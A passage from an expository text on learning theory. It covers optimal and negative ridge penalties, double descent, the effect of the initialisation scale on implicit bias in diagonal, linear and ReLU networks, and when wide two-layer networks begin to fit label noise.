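*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to prove that more data never increase the error of a student with the best penalty. Adding a training example never lowers an eigenvalue of the input correlation matrix, so no term in the error rises. The proof covers any linear teacher and any number of examples if the inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions. It also covers penalties above the optimum.

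A similar theorem shows that, with the best penalty, enlarging the model never raises the error. Here the teacher's rule stays fixed and a larger model sees a random projection of the input with more dimensions, whereas in the previous section's teacher-student model, every added weight also made the rule harder to learn.

These results depend on tuning the penalty. At r = 1 in the running example, the error is 0.56 with the optimal penalty and about 2.4 with one a hundred times smaller. With a penalty a hundred times larger than the optimum, the error is about 1.1, only slightly better than the 1.2 of a student that always outputs zero.

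Nakkiran and colleagues also tested less idealised models. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, they trained the output weights of networks with random first layers. Tuned decay removed the error peak whether they varied the number of examples or the number of hidden units. They then trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of images from 100 classes. With tuned decay, the test error fell almost steadily as width increased, but no single value of λ was best for every width.

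The guarantee does not extend to all data. In a counterexample by Nakkiran and colleagues, 98 per cent of inputs are (1, 0) with the label 1, and the rest are (0, 1) with a label of 20 or −20 at random. Even with the best penalty λ for each sample size, the expected error rises from less than 8.157 with one example to more than 8.179 with two. The same λ applies to a clean coordinate that needs no shrinkage and a noisy one that needs a lot. For Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that tuned decay still prevents a rise in error, and numerical checks support this.

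### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The best penalty is 1/SNR when the teacher's weights have no preferred direction. If they lie mainly along directions in which the inputs vary strongly, the best penalty can be zero or negative. This is the main theoretical objection to the claim that weight decay generally helps overparameterised models.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, first noticed the effect in measurements from the livers of 64 rats. They predicted ten chemical quantities from gene activity. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly gave the lowest error. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten quantities and close to the best for four others.

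They explain that a large number of weak inputs already acts as a penalty. For example, ten training examples might have one informative input, equal to 1 or −1, and 1,000 irrelevant inputs with a variance of 0.01 each. The minimum-norm solution uses all the inputs to fit the labels, because many small weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. The squared values of the informative input sum to 10 over the dataset, and the variances of the irrelevant inputs also sum to 10. The informative weight therefore ends at about 10/(10 + 10), or half, of its true value, even without an added penalty.

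Kobak and colleagues prove that this equivalence becomes exact as the number of irrelevant inputs grows while their total variance stays fixed. The irrelevant inputs then affect predictions as a penalty equal to their total variance would. In the example, an explicit penalty λ makes the informative weight about 10/(20 + λ) of its true value. A positive λ shrinks the weight further, but λ = −5 raises it to about two-thirds of its true value. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) likewise gives the best explicit penalty as the usual optimum minus the penalty that the noisy inputs already supply.

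Kobak and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 64 examples, in which all inputs were weakly correlated and contributed equally to the label. The best penalty became negative above about 600 inputs and reached −150 at 1,000. It was about −80 when they trained on 64 MNIST images, using 2,000 random features, to predict the value of handwritten digits. This figure excludes 20 of the 100 training sets, which had very small eigenvalues and for which negative penalties could make the error extremely large.

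Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, worked out when the sign changes. They split the test error into fitted noise and lost signal. Increasing the penalty always reduces the fitted noise, but its effect on the lost signal depends on how the teacher's weights relate to the input variances:

- If the teacher's weights are larger along high-variance directions, the best penalty is negative when there is little noise and the model is overparameterised.
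- If they are larger along low-variance directions, the best penalty is positive even without any noise.
- If they are unrelated to the input variances, the best penalty is the usual 1/SNR.

Enough label noise makes the best weight decay penalty positive in every case. In the examples studied, more heavily overparameterised models needed more noise for this to happen. With more training examples than weights, the best penalty is never negative.

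The best penalty can be negative only when the student is tested on inputs that differ from its training inputs. *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) derives the best penalty when the student is tested on its training inputs with new noisy labels. This penalty equals the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the teacher's squared weights along the eigenvectors, so it is always positive when there is noise, whichever way the teacher's weights point.

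A negative penalty is also hard to use in gradient descent. With a negative λ, any non-zero starting weight in a frozen direction grows exponentially instead of fading. In the other directions, the weights converge only if |λ| is smaller than the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. In practice, the result mainly implies that weight decay can be unnecessary or harmful when the data already provide enough shrinkage.

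The objection therefore refutes the claim that adding decay generally improves overparameterised models, but not the weaker claim, because decay still limits fitted noise. The objection also concerns decay that penalises all directions equally. Wu and Xu show that the best penalty of this general type shrinks each direction in inverse proportion to the teacher's expected squared weight there. The optimal strength of such a penalty is again positive whenever the labels contain noise, but choosing it requires knowledge of the teacher that is rarely available.

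### Data with a power-law spectrum

In images and text, the input variance typically falls off as a power law, with the variance along the i-th strongest direction proportional to 1/i^(1+α) for some positive α. With α = 0.5, the hundredth direction has a thousandth of the variance of the first. The independent model has a gap between the directions that matter and those that mainly absorb noise when r is away from 1, but there is no such gap here.

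*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) solves the training dynamics for such data using dynamical mean field theory. This method from statistical physics replaces a very large training system with a few equations for its average behaviour over time. Each direction has independent random fluctuations, but their size depends on the errors in all directions. A memory of past errors also slows learning in every direction. The model again learns strong directions fastest.

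In their main analysis, the teacher has no label noise, but random disturbances with variance proportional to 1/β act on the student's weights throughout training. The test error first falls as the student learns the strong directions, then rises as these disturbances accumulate in the weak ones. In simulations with 100 examples and 100 weights, stronger decay limited the late rise but had little effect on the lowest error or when it occurred. Decay acted too slowly to matter much by then, but it later damped the weak directions. Decay therefore adds little in this model if training stops at the right moment, whereas in the NetTalk experiment it also reduced the lowest error.

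The best stopping time in this theory is proportional to β and to α/(1 + α), and does not depend on the number of examples or weights. It grows linearly with β rather than logarithmically because the disturbances continue throughout training, whereas noise in fixed labels does not change. In very large models, the lowest error falls as (Pβ)^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 0.5, using eight times as many examples halves this error.

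Other work on power-law data supports the results for tuned decay. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024) finds that, with the best penalty, test error falls smoothly as either the model or the dataset grows. A penalty a hundred times smaller only partly removes the error peak, and one a hundred times larger raises the error at every size. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021) shows that error falls as quickly with noisy labels as with clean ones until the dataset is large enough for the noise to affect the rate. The same change in rate appeared in several real datasets with added label noise.

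The objection about negative penalties also applies here, but only for some spectra. *Generalization error of spectral algorithms* (2024) identifies power-law exponents for which the best method fits the training data more strongly than an unpenalised solution. When the i-th variance is proportional to 1/i, *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) finds that the built-in shrinkage can be too small to be worth cancelling. A negative penalty may then add more error by fitting noise than it removes by recovering lost signal. Gradient descent with a negative penalty can still help if it stops early, after slightly enlarging the weights along the strong directions but before the weights along the weak ones have fitted much noise.

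## How does the starting scale change what hidden layers learn?

In the linear student, the starting weights affect the final error only through the frozen directions. With hidden layers, the starting scale also affects how fast the network learns. Let w = ab be the effective weight of the small network f(x) = abx, and let G be the rate at which the loss falls as w rises. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate bG and b at the rate aG, so w changes at the rate (a² + b²)G. In a linear student, w would change at the rate G regardless of its size.

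Larger weights learn faster. If a network has many effective weights, each with its own factors, the ones that grow early gain a lead over the others. The starting scale determines how large this lead becomes, and therefore which solution training reaches among the many that fit the data. The effect remains even if the network's output starts at zero, so the antisymmetrical initialisation of Zhang and colleagues does not remove it.

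### Growth in proportion to size

The effect is easiest to calculate in a diagonal linear network, which gives each input x_i its own effective weight:

f(x) = Σ w_i x_i, with w_i = u_i² − v_i²

The trainable weights u_i and v_i all start at the same value s, the initialisation scale, so every effective weight starts at zero whatever the value of s. Subtracting the second square allows effective weights to become negative. The network can represent the same functions as a linear student and differs only in how it learns.

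With half the squared error as the loss, the pull G_i is the sum over the training examples of the remaining error times x_i. The chain rule gives

du_i/dt = 2G_i u_i and dv_i/dt = −2G_i v_i

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, like savings at compound interest. Let A_i be the total pull up to time t, which is the integral of G_i. Then u_i = s e^(2A_i) and v_i = s e^(−2A_i), so

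w_i = s²(e^(4A_i) − e^(−4A_i))

The speed of learning follows from this formula:

dw_i/dt = 4G_i √(w_i² + 4s⁴)

As long as w_i is much smaller than 2s², the square root stays close to 2s² and the network learns like a linear model. Once w_i is much larger than 2s², the square root is close to |w_i|, so w_i grows at a rate proportional to its size. The network therefore behaves linearly throughout training when s is large, but stops doing so almost immediately when s is tiny.

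Suppose the data pull on one effective weight with strength 1 and on another with strength 0.5, and that both pulls stay constant. When the first weight reaches 1, the second has reached 0.5 if the starting scale s is 10, about 0.1 if s = 0.1, and only 0.001 if s = 0.001. The first weight takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 1 at s = 0.001, compared with 1.2 at s = 0.1. In real training, the pulls weaken as the error shrinks, so once a few strongly pulled weights explain the data, the others grow little.

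### Dense and sparse solutions

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out which solution this process reaches. If training ends with zero error, the effective weights are those that fit the data with the smallest value of

Q(w) = s² Σ q(w_i/s²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

The proof starts from the total pulls A_i. Each is a linear combination of the i-th components of the training inputs, with the same coefficients for every i. Inverting the formula for w_i gives 4A_i = arcsinh(w_i/2s²), so arcsinh(w_i/2s²) is also a linear combination of this kind. Among all weights that fit the data, those that minimise a function with derivative arcsinh(w_i/2s²) meet the same condition. Integrating the derivative gives this function, Q. In a linear student that starts at zero, w_i itself is such a combination, so training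 finds the weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares.

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large s leads to the fit with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For large z, q(z) grows as |z| ln|z|, which makes Q nearly proportional to the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). A tiny s therefore leads to the fit with the smallest L1 norm, which is usually sparse, with most of its effective weights equal to zero.

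A single training example with the input (1, 2) and the target 2 shows the difference. It requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The smallest sum of squares is at (0.4, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the input. The smallest sum of absolute values is at (0, 1), because a unit of w₂ contributes twice as much to the output as a unit of w₁. Solving the formula for w_i gives the following results:

| Starting value s | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
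|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.253 | 0.873 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All five networks fit the example perfectly, but on the new input (1, 0) their predictions range from 0.40 to 0.01.

Which prediction is better depends on the true rule. If only k of d inputs matter, the smallest-L1 fit needs on the order of k ln d examples, whereas the smallest-L2 fit needs on the order of d. With 25 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 230 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors. For the Gaussian teacher of the earlier sections, however, all inputs matter. The smallest-L2 fit is on average the best of all exact fits there, so a diagonal network learning from that teacher would do better with large initial weights.

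The one-equation example reaches its sparse solution unusually easily. In general, the difference between a suitably rescaled Q and the L1 norm shrinks as 1/ln(1/s²), so reducing s from 0.01 to 0.0001 only halves it. Woodworth and colleagues prove that some problems require an exponentially small s. Near the minimum number of examples for sparse recovery, s must be extremely small, but with slightly more examples a much larger s is enough.

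Deeper diagonal networks, in which each effective weight is a difference of two D-th powers, also approach the smallest-L1 fit as the starting scale s shrinks. When D is 3 or more, s does not have to be nearly as small. An explicit penalty on the squared weights amounts to penalising the sum of |w_i|^(2/D), which equals the L1 norm only when D is 2. Small initial weights and L2 penalties can therefore favour different solutions in deep networks.

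Width matters too. If h hidden units contribute to each effective weight, their random products partly cancel, so the effective weight starts at about s²√h. The speed of learning depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is about s²h. A wide network can therefore learn lazily even when its weights and outputs are small. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) describes a width of h as equivalent to a starting scale √h times larger.

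Woodworth and colleagues tested this by training networks to complete a 10 by 10 table from 60 of its entries. In the true table, all rows were multiples of one another. The networks' predictions for the missing entries fit this pattern when s²h was well below 1, but stayed at their starting values when it was well above 1.

All these results concern the squared loss. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* points out that, for classification, training indefinitely leads to the same preference as starting with small weights, whatever the starting scale. Real training stops while the loss is still above zero, so the starting scale can still affect the result.

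### Sparse rules with noisy labels

Tiny starting weights alone do not protect a diagonal network against label noise, because training continues until the network fits every label. *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2019) therefore combined them with early stopping. Noise makes the irrelevant weights grow too, but usually more slowly than the signal makes the relevant ones grow. If all weights start small enough, the relevant ones reach their full size while the others are still negligible.

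For P examples with noise variance σ_ε² and a true rule with k non-zero weights out of d, they prove that the squared distance between the learned and true weights is at most of the order of

k σ_ε² ln(d)/P

No method can guarantee a better order of error when k is much smaller than d. The starting value s has to be extremely small, and most of the simulations used 10⁻¹². Such a small value is practical because the number of steps grows only with ln(1/s).

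The guarantee requires that any small group of inputs be nearly uncorrelated across the training examples. Independent random inputs satisfy this condition if there are enough examples, but strongly correlated ones can violate it. The proof also requires the number of examples to grow with k², although simulations suggest that growth in proportion to k is enough.

Vaškevičius and colleagues compared their method with the lasso, a standard method that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The lasso shrinks every relevant weight by an amount that increases with d, but a diagonal network can learn large weights without shrinking them. When all relevant weights clearly exceed the noise, the network's error bound improves to k σ_ε² ln(k)/P, which no longer depends on d. With k = 25, d = 10,000, P = 500 and a noise variance of 1, the bound falls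 from 0.46 to 0.16, again ignoring constants.

In simulations with strong signals, Vaškevičius and colleagues found that the network matched a least-squares fit that used only the relevant inputs. They also compared the network with the lasso, which had an advantage because they chose its penalty using the true weights but chose the network's stopping time using held-out data.

### What a small start costs in time

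In *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) tracked all of training with dynamical mean field theory, which reduces the network to equations for one typical effective weight. They derived these equations with non-rigorous methods from physics, then proved them for a slightly modified network that cuts off very large weights.

Their networks behave very differently depending on the starting value s. From a large start, the network first learns like a linear model and fits the data within a time of about 1/s². If the true rule is sparse and there are fewer examples than inputs, this fit generalises badly. Without decay, training ends there. With decay of strength λ, the product u_i v_i shrinks from s² as s²e^(−λt), and the network begins to favour sparse solutions when this product falls to about 1. That happens at

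t ≈ 2 ln(s)/λ

For s = 10 and λ = 0.01, the network fits the data after about 0.01 units of time but does not reach the sparse solution until about 460. Researchers use the term "grokking" for such a long delay between fitting the training data and predicting well.

When the initial weights are small, the loss hardly changes at first. During this plateau, the relevant effective weights grow exponentially but are still too small to affect the output. With plentiful data and no decay, a weight whose true value is w* starts to affect the output noticeably at about time 2 ln(1/s)/|w*|, where s is the starting scale. For s = 0.01, this is about 9 units of time for a true weight of 1 and 18 for a true weight of 0.5. Each weight then converges quickly, so the network learns the weights one after another, starting with the largest.

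The final solution depends on the starting scale only when there are fewer examples than inputs and no weight decay. In that case, Woodworth and colleagues found that the network ends at the fit with the smallest Q. With decay, it ends at the lasso solution from any start. For a given effective weight w_i, the sum of the squares of u_i and v_i is smallest when one of them is zero, and that sum is then proportional to |w_i|. Weight decay therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the effective weights, whereas in the linear student it was an L2 penalty. It also limits how closely the network fits noisy labels, while a small start without decay does not.

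Without decay, a smaller starting scale s slows training all the way to the end, because the remaining training error shrinks as e^(−2γt) and γ is smaller for smaller s. For a sparse rule, starting smaller improves the final solution but makes it take longer to reach. With decay, weights can approach their final values arbitrarily slowly if their true size is close to the threshold below which decay removes them.

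Nishiyama and Imaizumi checked the theory in two experiments, one with 500 inputs, of which about a tenth mattered, and one with 100 samples and 200 features from a gene-expression dataset. The predicted final errors matched the results in both. The predicted training speeds were inaccurate for the gene data, but training was still slower with smaller initial weights.

### Fully connected linear networks

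In a diagonal network, each input has its own chain of weights. In a fully connected linear network with a single output, all inputs share the later layers, which changes the effect of a small start. Advani and Saxe reduced the training of such networks to a few equations. For two layers of weights, these are

τ dz_i/dt = u(c_i − μ_i u z_i)

τ du/dt = Σ z_i(c_i − μ_i u z_i)

Here z_i describes the first layer along the i-th eigenvector of the input correlation matrix, u describes the second layer, and their product uz_i is the effective weight along that eigenvector. As before, μ_i is the eigenvalue, and c_i measures how strongly the labels correlate with the inputs along the eigenvector. In deeper networks, u stands for all the later layers together. The reduction is exact only if the layers start out aligned with one another, but simulations that started from small random weights followed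 it closely.

Weights that are all zero never change, so training from small weights begins with a plateau. With a single direction and two layers, both weights grow exponentially at first, so making the initial weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by only about 2.3τ/c_i. In a chain of three equal weights, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square, so making the initial weights ten times smaller makes the plateau about ten times longer. This is one reason very small initial weights are impractical in deep networks.

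After the plateau, u scales the learning speed of all directions equally, and the network again learns directions with small eigenvalues last. Where both μ_i and c_i are zero, z_i never changes, so the frozen subspace remains. Its contribution to the output can even increase, because the growing u multiplies the initial z_i. Advani and Saxe conclude that large initial weights also harm deep linear networks when data are limited.

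Sharing u removes the preference for sparse solutions. In the example w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, a fully connected linear network that starts from tiny weights ends at (0.4, 0.8) rather than (0, 1). The sparse solution therefore depends on both small starting weights and separate chains. With several outputs, small starting weights can instead favour low-rank solutions, which use only a few independent combinations of the inputs.

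### Balance between layers

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, showed that the relative size of the layers also matters. They solved a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a(w·x), where a is the output weight and w is now the vector of first-layer weights. If both layers have the same learning rate, the quantity

δ = a² − ‖w‖²

never changes under gradient flow, because training always adds the same amount to a² and ‖w‖². If the learning rates differ, δ includes them, so choosing a separate rate for each layer has a similar effect to rescaling the starting weights.

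Kunin and colleagues call a start upstream if δ is positive, balanced if it is zero and downstream if it is negative. With a = 1 and ‖w‖ = 0.01, for example, the gradient for w is scaled by 1 and the gradient for a by 0.01. The first layer therefore learns much faster, which makes this an upstream start. The table summarises the extreme cases.

| Start | Faster layer | Linear network | ReLU network |
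|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | First | Lazy | Rich, and very fast if the overall scale is small |
| Balanced | Neither | Rich | Rich if the overall scale is small |
| Downstream | Last | Lazy, then slowly rich if the starting features cannot fit the data | Lazy, then slowly rich if the starting features cannot fit the data |

Upstream starts have opposite effects in ReLU and linear networks because turning w changes which inputs a ReLU unit responds to, but not which inputs a linear unit responds to. A ReLU unit responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary set by the direction of w, whereas a linear unit has no such boundary. If w has length 0.01, a change of about 0.01 is enough to turn it around completely, so a ReLU network can reorganise its features while its weights hardly move.

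Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU student to match a narrow ReLU teacher with 100 inputs. Test error was lowest when the overall scale was small and the start was upstream. In a two-dimensional version of the task, the student's hidden units aligned with the teacher's from a small upstream start but not from an equally small downstream one. In other experiments, upstream starts reduced the data needed to learn hierarchical rules and shortened the delay before grokking in modular arithmetic.

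Woodworth and colleagues seem to contradict this, because in their analysis the balance between layers makes no difference when the initial weights are tiny. They trained ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units on one-dimensional data. With tiny initial weights, the networks always joined the data points with straight lines. With large ones, they drew smooth curves whose shape depended on the balance. The results differ because the two groups reduced the scale differently. Woodworth and colleagues shrank all weights by the same factor, which also shrinks δ by the square of that factor and so makes the layers nearly balanced at the start. Kunin and colleagues kept δ fixed while they reduced the overall scale.

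Large initial weights can still produce rich features if the layers are balanced. Dominé and colleagues found an exact solution for how balanced two-layer linear networks train. Networks with large random initial weights learned along fast exponential curves, which usually indicate lazy learning, but their hidden layers ended with the same task-specific structure as those of networks with small initial weights. The solution assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions, so it does not cover frozen directions.

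### Starts that are too small

Woodworth and colleagues found that large starting weights increased test error on real images, but very small ones brought little further benefit. They trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying its usual starting weights by different factors. All the networks classified every training image correctly. Test error was about 1.4 per cent for factors up to 2 and about 2.4 per cent for factors of 50 or more. Training only the output layer gave an error of 2.7 per cent, which suggests that the networks with large starting weights did little feature learning.

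Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found that reducing the scale too far can raise the test error. They multiplied the network's output by a factor c and divided the learning rate by c. A smaller c makes the network learn features more strongly. For networks without biases, in which doubling a layer's weights doubles its output, they prove that scaling the output this way is equivalent to multiplying every starting weight by c^(1/L), where L is the number of layers, and using a suitable learning rate.

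They trained VGG19 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes. They tried many combinations of c and the learning rate, repeated each run three times and included only settings that reached at least 99 per cent training accuracy. In every network, accuracy on new images was highest at an intermediate c and fell on both sides of it. In one network on CIFAR-100, the best accuracy was 59.76 per cent at c = 1/16, compared with 53.57 per cent at the standard value of 1.

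Choosing c well mattered more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues used an image generator to produce pictures of ten dog breeds and controlled how many independent factors varied between them. As they raised this number from 32 to 128, the advantage of the best c over other values grew.

These experiments are less direct evidence about starting weights than the equivalence suggests. VGG19 used batch normalisation, as ResNets normally do. It rescales the output of each unit and so largely cancels the size of the weights before it. The equivalence proof does not cover networks with batch normalisation. The networks were also trained without data augmentation or weight decay, so the best scale could differ in ordinary practice.

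To explain the optimum, Yeom and colleagues analysed a balanced two-layer ReLU network that learns to separate two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. Training from small weights has two phases. The hidden units first turn towards the average of the training examples in their class, while the loss barely changes. The loss then falls, but the directions of the units stay almost the same. The remaining angle between a unit and the class average shrinks in proportion to √s, so making the starting scale s 100 times smaller makes the angle about ten times smaller.

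The average of a limited number of examples does not point exactly towards the true centre of the class. A network with very small initial weights follows this average too closely, which Yeom and colleagues call over-alignment. Larger initial weights allow a wider range of directions, which may include the true one but also includes many that fit the particular training examples and generalise poorly. The error above the lowest possible value is the sum of these two effects.

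The theorem gives only an upper bound for the second effect, so it does not by itself prove that an intermediate scale is best. It also assumes that any two training examples from the same class point in similar directions. A simulation with 50 examples, 128 inputs and 64 hidden units did not enforce this assumption, and the error was lowest at an intermediate starting scale.

With plentiful data, the average of the examples points towards the true centre, so over-alignment disappears and the best starting scale in this model tends to zero. The theory also predicts that the best output factor falls at least as fast as the inverse of the network's width and the inverse square of the number of training examples. When Yeom and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on different numbers of the generated dog pictures, the best factor followed this prediction closely.

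## When does a two-layer network start to fit noise?

A linear model trained for too long fits noise along directions in which the inputs barely vary. In a network with hidden layers, the features also change during training, so the linear formulas no longer give the time at which this begins. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated that time for wide networks with one hidden layer. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the true rule long before it fits the noise. If training continues, it eventually fits the noise and loses much of what it had learned.

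### A rule with one hidden direction

The network has d inputs and m hidden units:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_i σ(w_i·x)

Here σ is the activation function, w_i contains the first-layer weights of unit i, and a_i is the unit's output weight. Each w_i starts in a random direction and keeps length 1, so training changes only its direction. All output weights start at the same value and stay equal in the limit of many inputs, so a single number a describes them.

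The labels depend on one hidden direction u, also of length 1:

y = φ(u·x) + ε

The inputs x are Gaussian, φ is a nonlinear function and ε is noise with variance σ_ε². To learn the rule, the network has to find the direction u in d-dimensional space. The alignment v = u·w_i measures its progress; it is close to 0 for a random direction and equals 1 when a unit points along u. φ must have a linear component, which pulls the units towards u from the beginning.

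Only the output weights can start large or small in this model. In a small start, called mean-field initialisation, a begins at a constant such as 1, whatever the width. In a lazy start, a begins at γ√m, where m is the width and γ is a constant. With 10,000 hidden units and γ = 1, a lazy start has a = 100.

The network trains by gradient flow on the squared error over P examples. Montanari and Urbani first let P and d grow in proportion, then let the width m grow while the sample ratio r = P/(md) stays fixed. This ratio leaves out the m output weights, which are few compared with the md first-layer weights. Most of their examples of structured data use r = 0.3.

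### What dynamical mean field theory tracks

The network's error on a training example is a random function of the weights, because the example is random. Montanari and Urbani replace these functions with Gaussian ones with the same means and covariances. The test error at any given weights stays the same, because it depends only on those means and covariances. The replacement changes the detailed shape of the training error, and therefore the path that training takes.

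Dynamical mean field theory (DMFT) then reduces training to a few functions of time. These include the output weight a, the alignment v, and the overlaps between unit directions at two times, either for the same unit or for two different units. Other functions describe how a small push on a unit affects the units later. The theory has to track earlier times because the network trains on the same examples repeatedly, so its current errors depend on its earlier weights.

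The number of equations grows as m² for arbitrary starting weights, but stays the same at every width when all output weights start equal. Montanari and Urbani solved the equations numerically for increasing widths and derived how the solutions behave for very large m. The derivation is not rigorous, because they assumed how each quantity scales with m and then checked the assumption against the equations and the numerical solutions.

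### Three phases from a small start

| Time | Output weight a | Alignment v | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Rises | Training and test error fall together |
| Between 1 and m | Grows, but stays far below √m | Remains high | Training error falls slowly, test error hardly changes |
| Order m and later | Grows to order √m | Falls to order 1/√m | Training error falls to zero, test error rises |

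In the first phase, the units turn towards u. If φ has the same shape as the activation function, a and v approach 1, so every unit computes the true rule and the test error falls to σ_ε². For very wide networks, two ordinary differential equations describe this phase, and neither includes the label noise.

At finite width, the noise has a small effect that accumulates. Montanari and Urbani calculated the first correction to the two equations and found that *a* drifts upwards by an amount proportional to *t/m*. The drift is negligible at times of order 1 but becomes substantial at times of order *m*, when the equations for the first phase stop being accurate.

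In the last phase, the output weights (a) grow while the units turn away from u, so their alignment with u (v) shrinks. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. With 10,000 units, a might reach 100 while v falls to 0.01. The linear part of the rule contributes to the output in proportion to av, which is still 1, but a quadratic part contributes in proportion to av², which is now only 0.01. The network therefore keeps only the linear part of the rule.

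### Why fitting noise requires large output weights

Label noise has no pattern across examples, so the hidden units can fit it only by responding in many unrelated ways. The average of m unrelated responses has typical size a/√m. If a stays constant, this average shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, so a must grow to order √m to fit the noise.

A theorem that Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 sets an upper limit on how closely a network can match random noise on P examples. The limit is a multiple of a√(d/P), which equals a/√(rm), where a is the size of the output weights. The output weights must therefore be at least of order σ_ε√(rm) to fit noise of standard deviation σ_ε. For this reason, Montanari and Urbani use the average size of the output weights to measure the network's complexity.

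In the last phase, a changes much more slowly than everything else, so the training error is always close to the value it would reach if a were frozen at its current size. a stops growing when a/√m reaches a threshold at which gradient flow can fit every label. Small initial weights therefore lead to roughly the smallest output weights that let gradient flow fit the data.

### Large starts and pure noise

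A lazy start gives the network large output weights before training. At times of order 1/m, the network learns the linear part of the rule. At times of order 1, its units turn substantially, but at right angles to u, so they fit noise without learning more of the rule. If γ is above the threshold, the training error falls to zero in this phase while the test error stays the same. If γ is below the threshold, the output weights must grow over a time of order m before the training error can reach zero, and the test error rises as they grow.

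In an example from Montanari and Urbani, the linear part of the rule has variance 0.9, the nonlinear part 0.5 and the label noise 0.09. The theory predicts that the mean squared test error falls to 0.09 in the first phase from a small start, but only to 1.09 from a lazy start with γ = 1. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.49. The 1.09 is the sum of the label noise (0.09), the nonlinear part of the rule, which the network does not learn (0.5), and a random nonlinear function that the large output weights produce (0.5). This last term is proportional to γ².

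With γ replaced by the threshold, the same formula gives the error after a small start has led to overfitting. In this example the threshold is below 1, so the final error is between 0.59 and 1.09. The small start is still better than the lazy one, but it has lost at least half of its advantage.

Making a lazily trained network wider can increase its test error. In the examples where the activation function had a quadratic component, the error rose towards its infinite-width value as the width m increased. Montanari and Urbani suggest that narrower networks keep enough alignment, of order 1/√m, to learn some of the quadratic part of the rule.

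They also trained networks on labels that were pure noise. From small initial weights, the units turn substantially by times of order √m, but the training error hardly changes until times of order m. In between, the output weights grow as ct/√m, where c is proportional to σ_ε√r. With a noise standard deviation of 0.6, r = 0.3 and the activation function in their simulations, c is about 0.22. At a width m of 10,000, the output weights have grown by only about 2 at time 1,000, but fitting the noise requires weights of order √m, which is 100. For large m, the course of the last phase does not depend on the constant at which the output weights start, so reducing this constant further would not delay the fitting of noise.

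### Proof and simulations

Montanari and Urbani also prove a lower bound on the overfitting time that does not rely on the Gaussian approximation. Under gradient flow, the output weights can grow at most linearly in time, at a rate that does not depend on m. Combined with a bound on complexity, this shows that the gap between test and training error is at most of order

(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m

where a₀ bounds the starting output weights and a₁ depends on r, the noise and the activation function. The gap therefore stays small at times well below m^(1/4). The proof requires a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU.

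This guarantee is much weaker than the DMFT prediction. For a network with m = 10,000 units, m^(1/4) is only 10. Doubling the width doubles the predicted time, but the network must be 16 times as wide to double the guaranteed time. A second theorem confirms the equations for the first phase, but only up to times that grow as the cube root of ln m.

To test the predictions, Montanari and Urbani trained two-layer networks with stochastic gradient descent. On pure noise, the output weights and training errors agreed well with DMFT. When they plotted a/√m against t/m, the curves for different widths nearly coincided, which supports an overfitting time of order m. They made a similar comparison for data with a hidden direction, using 200 inputs and a noise standard deviation of 0.3, but their numerical solutions were not enough to determine exactly how the overfitting time depends on width for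 such data. All these tests used synthetic Gaussian inputs.

### Width, data and stopping time

Small initial output weights delay the fitting of noise but do not prevent it. They make early stopping easier because, in a wide network, the test error stays almost constant between times of order 1 and order m. The best stopping time is around the end of the first phase, but stopping somewhat later increases the test error only slightly.

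The prediction that wider networks overfit later assumes a fixed sample ratio r, so doubling the number of hidden units also doubles the number of examples. The required output weight is of order σ_ε√(rm), which equals σ_ε√(P/d), so it depends on the number of examples per input dimension and not on the width itself. The result therefore does not show that adding hidden units delays overfitting on a fixed dataset.

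### Losing the feature on fresh data

A network can also lose a learned feature without fitting noise. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a similar two-layer network that receives a large batch of fresh examples at every step. The units first turn quickly towards u, while the output weights change much more slowly. Depending on the network's state after this phase, the alignment either persists or fades to zero as the output weights grow without limit.

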